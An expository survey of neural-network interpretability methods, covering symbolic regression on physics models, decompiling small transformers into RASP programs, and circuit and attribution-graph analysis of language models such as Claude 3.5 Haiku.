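Compressing the dimensions caused nearly all of the increase in perplexity, and the formulas added little or nothing. The same was true for most of the 28 layers when the researchers replaced them one at a time. The exception was the second layer, where compression raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by almost 2,000.

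Perplexity rises by 0.57 when the least important layer is removed and by 0.44 when formulas replace it. By this measure, the formulas recover only about a fifth of what the layer contributes. They can help make a model faster, but they don't explain most of what the layer does.

### A formula for a particle-physics classifier

Vent and colleagues looked for a formula for ParticleNet-Lite, a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. A jet can start from a quark or a gluon, and gluon jets tend to contain more particles. The network receives data on up to 100 particles per jet. Since this is too much for symbolic regression, the researchers chose seven summary quantities that physicists already use, trained a small network on them, and fitted a formula to the small network's output:

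0.89·tanh³( 0.008·C² / (p²·(C − 0.29)²) − 0.008·S·r + 0.56/n ) + 0.061

A value near 1 means "quark". The variable n is the number of particles divided by 100, S measures the variety of particle types, and r compares two measures of how the jet spreads around its axis. C and p describe how momentum is distributed among the particles. The function tanh keeps the result within bounds. The formula has 26 nodes and uses five of the seven quantities.

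A physicist can derive consequences from this formula and check them. The term 0.56/n lowers the score as the number of particles rises, as expected. Less obviously, when C is very close to 0.29, the first term becomes so large that the output is about 0.95 whatever the particle count. This might be a real feature of the small network or a side effect of the fit, and running the network on such jets would show which.

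The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen quark jet a higher score than a randomly chosen gluon jet. The formula and the small network both reached 0.874, while ParticleNet-Lite reached 0.902. The formula therefore describes the small network, but both lack part of what ParticleNet-Lite uses.

Equal AUC is also weak evidence that a formula matches a network, because AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks the jets. When Vent and colleagues used only the particle count, the formula 17.7 divided by the count had the same AUC, 0.839, as much longer formulas that followed the network's output far more closely, so they also compared the distributions of scores.

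Five more runs of the search for the 26-node formula produced algebraically different formulas that performed equally well, so the individual terms are not a reliable guide to what the network computes. The search also influences the formula's form, because once a function such as tanh appears in a good formula, PySR tends to keep building on it and try few alternatives.

### A transformer that predicted orbits

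The graph network in the particle experiments had a part that could naturally represent the force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a transformer, which has no such part. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

To find out whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, they trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force and ran PySR on its predictions, with the two masses and the distance as variables. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m1·m2/r². When they repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, among them:

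F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m1))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1)

Three of the five equations don't contain the distance. In a control test, another model received the true positions, velocities and masses, and PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions on every sample. The failure therefore comes from the transformer's predictions, not the search program.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the same trained transformer made all the predictions, so it computes a single function, and the five formulas are attempts to approximate it. Symbolic regression returns its best candidate even if no good one exists. For example, cos(cos(2.19·m1)) always lies between 0.54 and 1 and cannot fit a force that weakens with distance. Some of the variation among the formulas may also come from the search, as it did in the quark and gluon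 study. The experiment is good evidence that the transformer's predicted forces don't follow Newton's law, but we learn little from the formulas about what it computes instead.

A separate test without formulas supports the negative result. Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the transformer on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the planets' physical state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

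These tests all concern the transformer's outputs after further training. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside such models and argue that the failure came from the transformer's setup. The setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as an unrelated symbol, so the transformer first had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler data with continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs, which kept errors from building up.

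They then used linear probes, which test whether a linear function of a network's internal activations can predict a chosen quantity. The result depended on how many past positions were available to the transformer.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformer given two positions represented Newton's force almost exactly. This makes sense because the last two positions and the force determine where the planet goes next. The one given 100 positions represented the ellipse of the orbit, which is how Kepler described planetary motion before Newton. Transformers given more positions also predicted better.

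A transformer can therefore predict orbits accurately from a compact law that isn't Newton's. Searching such a model for a force law would fail or return nonsense. Symbolic regression can find the law the model does use only if the researcher supplies suitable variables and applies it to the right component. Probes have a similar limitation, since Liu and colleagues had to know in advance which quantities to test for. They did not extract a formula from their transformers, but suggest symbolic regression on the activations as a possible next step.

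### Networks built to be read as formulas

Some researchers avoid the search by designing networks that are already formulas. Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, study networks that combine ratios of polynomials with functions chosen by the user, such as sines and exponentials. A penalty during training pushes unnecessary coefficients towards zero, leaving a short formula. They prove that if the network can express the true law, and the data determine that law uniquely, training recovers it in the limit of complete, noiseless measurements. Real data are incomplete and noisy, and users often don't know whether the functions they chose are sufficient.

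Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu and others introduced in 2024, are the best-known design of this kind. Every connection applies a learned curve to a single number, and the units only add up the results. A reader can plot each curve and, if it resembles a familiar function such as a sine, replace it with that function. The network can compute exclusive-or with only one curve that isn't a straight line. It adds x1 and x2, then applies a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0.

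Kolmogorov-Arnold networks were slower to train than ordinary networks, as their inventors acknowledged. Yu, Yu and Wang compared the two types in 2024 at equal size or with equal computation and found that ordinary networks generally did better on images, text and audio. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks did better only at fitting formulas, and ordinary networks matched them there when they used the same kind of learned curve. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks also quickly become harder to read as they grow, since connecting two layers of 100 units takes 10,000 curves.

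## Programs recovered from transformers

A program can describe a network that sorts or copies lists of any length, because the same instructions apply to long and short inputs. A formula is a poor description of such a network because it has a fixed list of variables. For transformers, researchers use a small programming language called RASP, whose operations correspond to parts of the network. A method published in 2026 recovers programs of this kind from transformers trained in the ordinary way.

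### The parts of a transformer and their counterparts in RASP

A transformer gives each position in its input a vector (a list of numbers), which is the sum of a vector for the token there and a vector for the position itself. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. First, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores the positions it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. Then a small feed-forward network, here called the per-position layer, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

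Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP around these steps:

| RASP operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise operation | computes a value at each position from other values at that position | per-position layer |
| Select | marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition | attention weights |
| Aggregate | averages a value over the selected positions | averaging in an attention head |

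This program reverses a string:

flip = select(indices, length − indices − 1, ==)

reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)

The letters of "hey" have indices 0, 1 and 2. Position 0 selects the position with index 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, so it receives the letter y. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Parity, which equals exclusive-or on strings of two symbols, also has a short RASP program:

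share = aggregate(all positions, 1 if token is 1, else 0)

count = share · length

answer = "yes" if count is odd

For the string 11, the share is 1 and the count is 2, so the answer is "no". On two symbols, the last line needs a function that is 0, 1 and 0 at counts of 0, 1 and 2, which the two hidden units of the exclusive-or network compute. On three symbols, the function must rise again at a count of 3, and every further symbol adds another change of direction. A layer with n ReLU units can change slope at most n times as the count grows, so no fixed layer can compute this line for strings of every length. This limit doesn't show in the RASP program because RASP allows any element-wise operation.

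Later dialects of RASP are stricter. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used one called RASP-L to study length generalization, the ability to give correct answers on inputs longer than those in training. Another dialect, C-RASP, can only count symbols and compare the counts. Work on these dialects led to the conjecture that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs if the task has a short program. Even if the conjecture is right, a trained transformer may not run that program.

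### Compiled transformers and restricted ones

Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of their programs with those of trained transformers. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity varied, and the patterns for string reversal matched only partly.

For several years, researchers could connect programs and transformers only under special conditions. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights, so researchers already know the resulting network's algorithm. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) tried to recover the code from such compiled weights. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained a restricted transformer from scratch. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that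 their constraints make the network discrete, so it can be converted into a readable program after ordinary gradient-based training. None of this work explains a transformer trained without such constraints.

Different programs can solve the same task, so knowing a transformer's task is not enough to infer its program. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting to detect duplicates. The researchers compiled each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate, so a transformer's program could not be inferred from its accuracy.

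### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite an ordinary trained GPT-2-style transformer as an equivalent program and then shorten the program. Their dialect, D-RASP, uses the same weighted averages as real attention, whereas the original RASP uses yes-or-no selection.

The translation keeps track of tokens and positions instead of the transformer's internal vectors. Let token(i) be a list with a 1 for the token at position i and zeros elsewhere, and let pos(i) do the same for the position. The vector that enters the first layer is E·token(i) + P·pos(i), where E and P are learned matrices. An attention head with matrices Q and K scores a pair of positions i and s as follows:

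score(i, s) = (E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ · QᵀK · (E·token(s) + P·pos(s))

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each combination of token and position. The first is

token(i)ᵀ · (EᵀQᵀKE) · token(s)

The matrix in the middle has one row and one column per token, and each entry measures how strongly one token attends to another. A reader can interpret these rows and columns, unlike the dimensions of the internal vectors. Each of the four terms becomes a select line. The head's output is a weighted average of tokens plus a weighted average of positions, so it becomes two aggregate lines. The per-position layer becomes an element-wise operation, and "project" lines convert the resulting variables into logits. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines.

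Layer normalization prevents this algebra from treating the parts of the sum separately, because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which depends on the whole vector. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that dividing by a constant instead would barely change the transformer's outputs. They prove that if the assumption holds exactly, the program and the transformer have the same output on every input.

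The program grows exponentially with the number of layers. With four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, so their number grows fivefold. The method also tries to split the per-position layer into a separate function for each variable, which doubles the number again. Each head then needs a select line for every pair of variables in the next layer. The formula that Huang and colleagues give for program length leads to these figures:

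| Layers, with four heads each | Variables after the last layer | Lines in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

Like the exact decision tree of a ReLU network, the full program is correct but far too long to read.

### Shortening the program

To shorten it, Huang and colleagues use interventions. They replace the value that one component sends to another with a constant, which cannot carry any information about the input. If the output hardly changes, they remove the connection. A training procedure tests all the connections together by minimising

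difference from the original model + λ · number of connections

The first term compares the output probabilities of the shortened and the original model, and λ sets how strongly the procedure favours short programs. The procedure starts with connections between whole components, then moves to individual paths through the network, and ends with single select terms. It never writes out the full program, so the 16 million lines in the table are a calculated figure. During the same training, it also fits the constants that replace layer normalization.

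The next step replaces the remaining matrices with named operations, called primitives, from a library. For example, the primitive "k == q − 1" makes each position select the one before it. For per-position layers, one primitive sets the largest entry of a list to 1 and the others to 0. A primitive may replace a matrix if the program still agrees with the transformer about as often as before. If no primitive works for a matrix, the method pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers. For a per-position layer without a primitive, the method displays sample inputs and outputs for a person to interpret.

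Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program agrees with the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. The two agree on an input only if they make the same prediction at every position that counted in training, so one different token in a long answer is a disagreement. The researchers vary λ and keep the shortest program that reaches 90%.

This criterion measures fidelity, and the final program is not exact in the way the first step is. Its learned constants and refitted per-position functions are included because they reproduce the transformer's outputs. The program is still more likely to be faithful than a tree fitted only to answers, because its lines come from the transformer's own weights and the interventions test which connections matter.

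The primitives also reduced accuracy somewhat. Agreement fell from 92% to 80% for one program and from 94% to 86% for another, leaving both below the 90% threshold that Huang and colleagues apply before this step. Across all the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the per-position operations, so people still have to interpret most operations themselves.

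### Two recovered programs

One of the tasks is to find the most frequent letter in a string. The input consists of a start marker, the letters and a separator, after which the transformer must output the answer. The recovered program has three lines, given here in simplified notation:

1. a1 = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
2. logits = project(a1, each letter to itself)
3. prediction = softmax(logits)

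Suppose the letters are o, b, r and o. By the separator, the transformer has read six tokens, including the two markers. Line 1 computes the share of each token. Line 2 multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 and gives the markers nothing:

| Token | Share in a1 | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| o | 2/6 | 3,333 |
| b | 1/6 | 1,667 |
| r | 1/6 | 1,667 |
| start marker | 1/6 | 0 |
| separator | 1/6 | 0 |

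Line 3 turns the logits into probabilities, and the gap is so large that o gets almost all of the probability. Line 2 has to leave out the markers because in a string of one letter they are as frequent as the letter. The order of the letters doesn't matter, since no line uses positions.

Huang and colleagues obtained this program from a one-layer transformer and an equivalent one from a four-layer transformer. The full translation of the four-layer transformer would have had 16,201,616 lines, but three lines were enough.

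A second program copies a list in which no number occurs twice. Its first attention step stores, at every position, the token that came just before. Its second step looks for an earlier position whose stored token equals the current token, and outputs the token found there. With the list 1, 3, 4, 2, it works like this:

| Current token | Position the program finds | Output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | the 1, which follows the start marker | 1 |
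| 1 | the 3, which follows 1 | 3 |
| 3 | the 4, which follows 3 | 4 |
| 4 | the 2, which follows 4 | 2 |
| 2 | the separator, which follows 2 | end marker |

The separator needs a special rule, which sends it to the position after the start marker. In the last row, the program finds only the separator, which it never outputs, so a small constant favouring the end marker makes it output that marker instead. Researchers had already found this two-step mechanism in language models and named it the induction head.

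The program should also fail to copy lists in which the same token is followed by different tokens. In the list 1, 3, 1, 4, both 3 and 4 follow a 1, so the second step returns a mixture of the two. Huang and colleagues also trained transformers to copy random strings of two symbols, which repeat freely, and even the best transformer copied none of the strings longer than 100 tokens correctly.

### Which transformers could be decompiled

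The experiments used small transformers with up to four layers and four heads per layer. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a transformer as generalizing if it solved at least 90% of the inputs longer than 100 tokens. There were 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and counting, and 17 formal languages of the kind that people also describe with finite automata. For the languages, the transformer had to predict which symbols could come next. The table uses the best transformer for each task:

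| | Generalized and decompiled | Generalized, not decompiled | Did not generalize, not decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

No transformer in this table that failed to generalize could be decompiled. On parity, one of the tasks where transformers failed to generalize, the best transformer was correct on 94% of strings up to length 50 but only 63% of those longer than 100, where guessing would give about 50%.

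The successes vary in difficulty. Three of the nine languages need no attention. The program for strings that contain only 1s is a constant, and the program for each of the other two is a table that lists which symbols may follow the current one.

The program for nested brackets is more informative. The language allows brackets up to four deep, written with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. An automaton would store the current depth and update it with each symbol. The transformer's program instead computes the shares of a, b and the start marker among the tokens so far, and a per-position operation compares them. Another a may follow only if

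share of a − share of b < 4 · share of the start marker

Attention produces averages, so the transformer has proportions rather than counts. But the start marker always appears exactly once, so its share is that of a single token and can serve as the unit for measuring depth. This is one way a transformer can track nesting without passing a state from one symbol to the next.

The same program uses only shares, so it treats the string "ba" as balanced, although the closing bracket comes first. The transformer may make the same mistake, but Huang and colleagues trained the transformers and measured agreement only on valid strings, so the 90% figure does not cover such inputs. One would have to run the transformer on "ba" to find out.

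A transformer's program can also change during training while its performance stays almost the same. In one copying task, symbols could repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols could not. At training step 3,300, the program matched the two symbols of a pair with separate select operations. By the end of training, it combined three neighbouring symbols into one variable, then compared those combinations. Test accuracy was over 99% at both points.

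### Programs and circuits

The pruning step comes from research on circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that are enough to produce one behaviour. A circuit usually applies to one particular template, such as a sentence pattern in which a name always appears in the same place, because the usual methods find connections between specific positions, and words shift position if the sentence gets longer.

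When a transformer copies a list, the symbol it needs next can be anywhere in the list, so a graph of positions would have to connect the output to all of them. A list of 150 numbers would need a larger graph than a list of 50. The program handles both lists with one instruction, which finds the position whose preceding token equals the current one. Huang and colleagues make this possible by pruning with the same replacement constant at every position, whereas the method they adapted learns a separate constant for each.

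A program also leaves out where in the network an operation happens. For the most-frequent-letter task, Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Pruning produced seven different graphs, but all ten transformers had the same program. This makes programs easier to compare across networks, but an engineer who wants to change a particular transformer still needs its graph to find the right head.

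### What a failure to decompile means

Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence about how transformers work. They think a transformer that doesn't generalize probably relies on many entangled heuristics, so there is no short program to find and the method correctly returns none.

Two transformers trained to count from one number to another had the same size and differed only in the learning rate. The one that solved 95% of the longest inputs could be decompiled, while the one that solved none of them could not, so the architecture did not prevent decompilation. Keeping the original layer normalization did not help much, because most of the transformers that could not be decompiled still needed a large share of their connections.

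The five languages in the middle column of the earlier table are evidence against such a general reading. Their transformers were correct on every test string, including the longest, but the method failed because a constant could not replace their layer normalization. One of these languages is brackets nested up to three deep. The method recovered counting programs from the transformers for depths 2, 4 and 12, and the same rule with a limit of 3 would solve this case. The depth-3 transformer may have used layer normalization as part of its calculation, and D-RASP has no operation for layer normalization. A richer programming language might describe that calculation in a few lines.

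Huang and colleagues also tested six transformers that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor beyond length 100. The standard procedure requires a program to match a transformer's outputs at all lengths, including its errors on long inputs. When they required agreement only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six, so those three have a manageable description on the inputs they handle well. The other three could not be decompiled even then, which is better evidence of a complicated mechanism than failure under the standard procedure.

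The link between generalization and decompilation is also weaker when the random starting weights vary. Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. In the task of finding the majority symbol in each of three interleaved strings, two transformers could be decompiled although none of the ten generalized. In the copying task with unique pairs, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled.

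Across many transformers, those that generalize are much more likely to have a short D-RASP program. But failing to recover one from a particular transformer is weak evidence about that transformer, because the failure may also come from layer normalization, errors on long inputs or the limits of D-RASP. If researchers attributed every failure to the transformer, no result could count against the method. A fairer test would use transformers that are known to contain a short program but still use layer normalization.

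### Full language models

No one has yet decompiled a full language model in this way. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and Huang and colleagues say in their conference slides that a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program. Such a model has to store grammar and many facts, which no short program could contain. Huang and colleagues think it may still contain short programs for particular tasks. The best evidence for this is the induction head, which other researchers have found in real language models and which works like the copying program above.

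Size is one obstacle. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the same formula gives it about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning avoids writing out every line, but it helps only if few connections matter, and a model that does many things probably needs most of its connections. The tables also grow with the vocabulary. The token-pair tables in the experiments had at most about 150 rows and columns, while a language model's vocabulary can have 50,000 tokens.

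Layer normalization may be easier to deal with. In 2025, Baroni and colleagues retrained language models up to the size of GPT-2 XL to work without it and found only a small loss in performance. The program would describe the retrained model, which may compute its answers differently from the original. The method also assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, but many newer language models represent positions differently.

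Sun and Toneva suggest studying a small model in place of a large one if both use the same algorithm. They test for this by comparing the models' internal representations, without first working out the algorithm. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, the test grouped Pythia models of very different sizes together and separated them from GPT-2 models, in line with earlier circuit studies. A researcher could then try to decompile only the smallest model in a group, though even that model would be far larger than any transformer decompiled so far.

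## Graphs of a network's internal computation

Researchers have drawn graphs of how language models process particular prompts, though no one has turned a full language model into a program. What a graph can explain depends on what its nodes and edges represent.

| Graph | A node is | An edge means |
|---|---|---|
| Part graph of an image network | a pattern for one part of an object, such as a head | two patterns tend to appear together in a fixed arrangement |
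| Circuit | an attention head, a layer or a single unit | one component's output affects another enough to matter for a task |
| Attribution graph | a learned feature that is active on one prompt | one feature adds a certain amount to another's input |

### Part graphs from image networks

The filters of an image network detect patterns at every position in the image. In later layers, one filter often responds to several parts of an object, such as a horse's head and its leg. In 2018, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues introduced the explanatory graph, which splits such filters into separate part patterns and represents each pattern as a node. An edge connects patterns in different layers that tend to be active together at a consistent distance from each other. The method needs no labels for the parts, and a node usually marked the same part in different images.

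These edges record only that two patterns occur together. The pattern for a horse's head may accompany the one for its neck just because horses have both, so an engineer can't use the graph to predict what the network would do if a node were disabled. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues used the network's own weights as edges instead. In one image classifier, they found a car detector that had positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its field and from a wheel detector in the lower part. They called such a piece of a network a circuit.

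### Circuits of attention heads and layers

In language models, the nodes of a circuit are often whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and researchers find the edges by intervention. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023:

1. Choose a task, and pair each prompt with an altered version that calls for a different answer.
2. Start from a graph of all connections between heads and layers.
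3. Work backwards from the output. At each connection, replace the value it carries with the value from the altered prompt.
4. If the output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, remove the connection for good.

One test of the automated search used a circuit that Michael Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model favours endings above 32. Attention heads carry the start year to the last position, where late feed-forward layers raise the probability of larger numbers. The search kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and all 68 were in the circuit found by hand.

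The result depends on the threshold and the altered prompts, and more than one circuit may pass the same test. The search identifies which heads matter but not what they do, so a person still has to work out, for example, that a head carries the start year.

### Replacing layers with sparse features

Heads and layers are large, and each takes part in many unrelated behaviours. Single units are smaller but often no easier to interpret, because one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them.

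In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built graphs from learned features instead. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

They first trained a transcoder, a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. It learns to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but it has far more units, and training penalises it for using many of them at once. These units are the features. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads the model's internal vector at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones:

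a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( Wenc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of Wdec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′)

Here x(ℓ) is the internal vector at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) contains the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the layer's true output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

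The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its feed-forward layers. The best replacement model for the research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model to each prompt to bring it closer to the original. They run the original model, record the difference between the transcoder's output and the true output at each layer and position, and add it back as an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the layer normalization denominators at their values on that prompt. The adjusted model then produces exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence for the features, because error nodes would make up the difference for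 any transcoder, even an untrained one.

### Edges as attributions

With attention and normalization frozen, every path from one feature to the input of the next is linear. The strength of an edge from source s to target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation. This is the gradient multiplied by the input, one of the attribution scores described earlier, applied between two internal features. An attribution graph therefore joins the two approaches, since its structure is symbolic and its edges are gradient-style attributions.

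A gradient normally describes only tiny changes, but here the paths are linear, so the incoming edges and any constant term add up exactly to the target's input. This holds only while attention stays frozen. In the real model, changing a feature can also change where later heads attend.

The exclusive-or network needs no transcoder, because its two hidden units are already easy to interpret. At (1, 1), its graph has these edges:

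| Edge | Activation × weight | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 and x2 → h1 | 1 × 1 | 1 each |
| x1 → h2 and x2 → h2 | 1 × 1 | 1 each |
| h1 → output | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| h2 → output | 1 × (−2) | −2 |

Integrated Gradients gave both inputs a score of 0 here, and the plain gradient gave −1. The graph splits the −1 for x1 into +1 through h1 and −2 through h2. This split shows that h2 cancels h1, which a single score per input cannot express.

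At (0, 1), h2 is inactive and drops out of the graph, so the graph doesn't show that setting x1 to 1 would reverse the answer. Attribution graphs of language models have the same gap, because by default they contain only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for well-known people suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to compare it with a question about an invented name, where the "can't answer" features are active.

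### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the strength of all paths between two nodes, whatever their length. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained, compared with 236 at a threshold of 95%.

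The researchers then group features with similar roles into a "supernode" and name it. When the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts were active. Only the word's first letter mattered on this prompt, so the researchers treated the three as one node. No automatic grouping method worked well enough, so the simplified diagrams in their papers depend on human judgement.

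### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to investigate whether Haiku reasons in two steps when it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group named "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. Both paths lead to a "say Austin" group, which raises the probability of the answer. The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so the route through Texas and the shortcut are not mutually exclusive explanations.

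The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They inhibited a group of features by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku output other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku's outputs were not capitals.

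They then replaced the features for Texas with features for California, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this answer, so the swap is good evidence that a representation of the state affects the output. It does not measure how much that link contributed to the original answer.

The changes inside the model are weaker evidence for the graph than they appear. Suppose feature A excites B, and B excites C. The intervention that suppresses A holds attention fixed and directly changes the values that B reads, so B weakens almost by construction. Only the effects on C and the output test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect, and often needed changes larger than switching a feature off.

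The graphs have also suggested mechanisms that researchers did not expect. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. Changing these features affected the last word only when the change was made at that position. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

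### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and they write that even in these cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to nodes, weighted by each node's influence, that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt without starting at an error node. For a prompt that the research model completed with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report:

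| Transcoder with 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With the better transcoder, 20% of the weighted inputs came from error nodes, and 39% of the influence on the output started at them. Error nodes can make up a much larger share of the graph when the prompt is unusual. When a user hid a request for malware in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so no one could trace why Haiku refused.

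The remaining features may also work differently from the mechanisms in the original model. Across 20 prompts, a feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the adjusted replacement model and in the original. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers.

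Cross-layer features can also hide steps in the computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven successive features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph merged them into features at the first layer. That graph is easier to read, but if the model really strengthens its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer, the graph omits those steps.

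### Later work on attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, and other groups wrote their own versions. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations report that these versions reproduced many of the original findings on small models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) later applied the method to a Gemma model that handles both images and text, with human experts deriving the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the method to an image generator.

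The joint review also explains why a correct graph may not reveal an algorithm. A graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but the attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Transcoders learn to preserve information but not its geometry, so they can break a smooth structure into separate cases. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used cross-layer transcoders to recover interesting structure in GPT-2's greater-than circuit, but also found hints that they divided the mechanism up differently from the model.

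A more serious omission was that the original graphs held attention fixed, so they could not show why the model attended where it did. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not why the model attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap by multiplying out the attention score, as in the translation of transformers into programs. This method gives one term for each pair of features and lists the largest terms.

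For "Sally", one important pair consisted of features used to find the name of an aunt or uncle and a feature that marked "Sally" as such a name. An earlier head had copied that information from "Aunt" to "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the marking feature from the attention calculation in the relevant heads, Haiku suggested generic names for aunts. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

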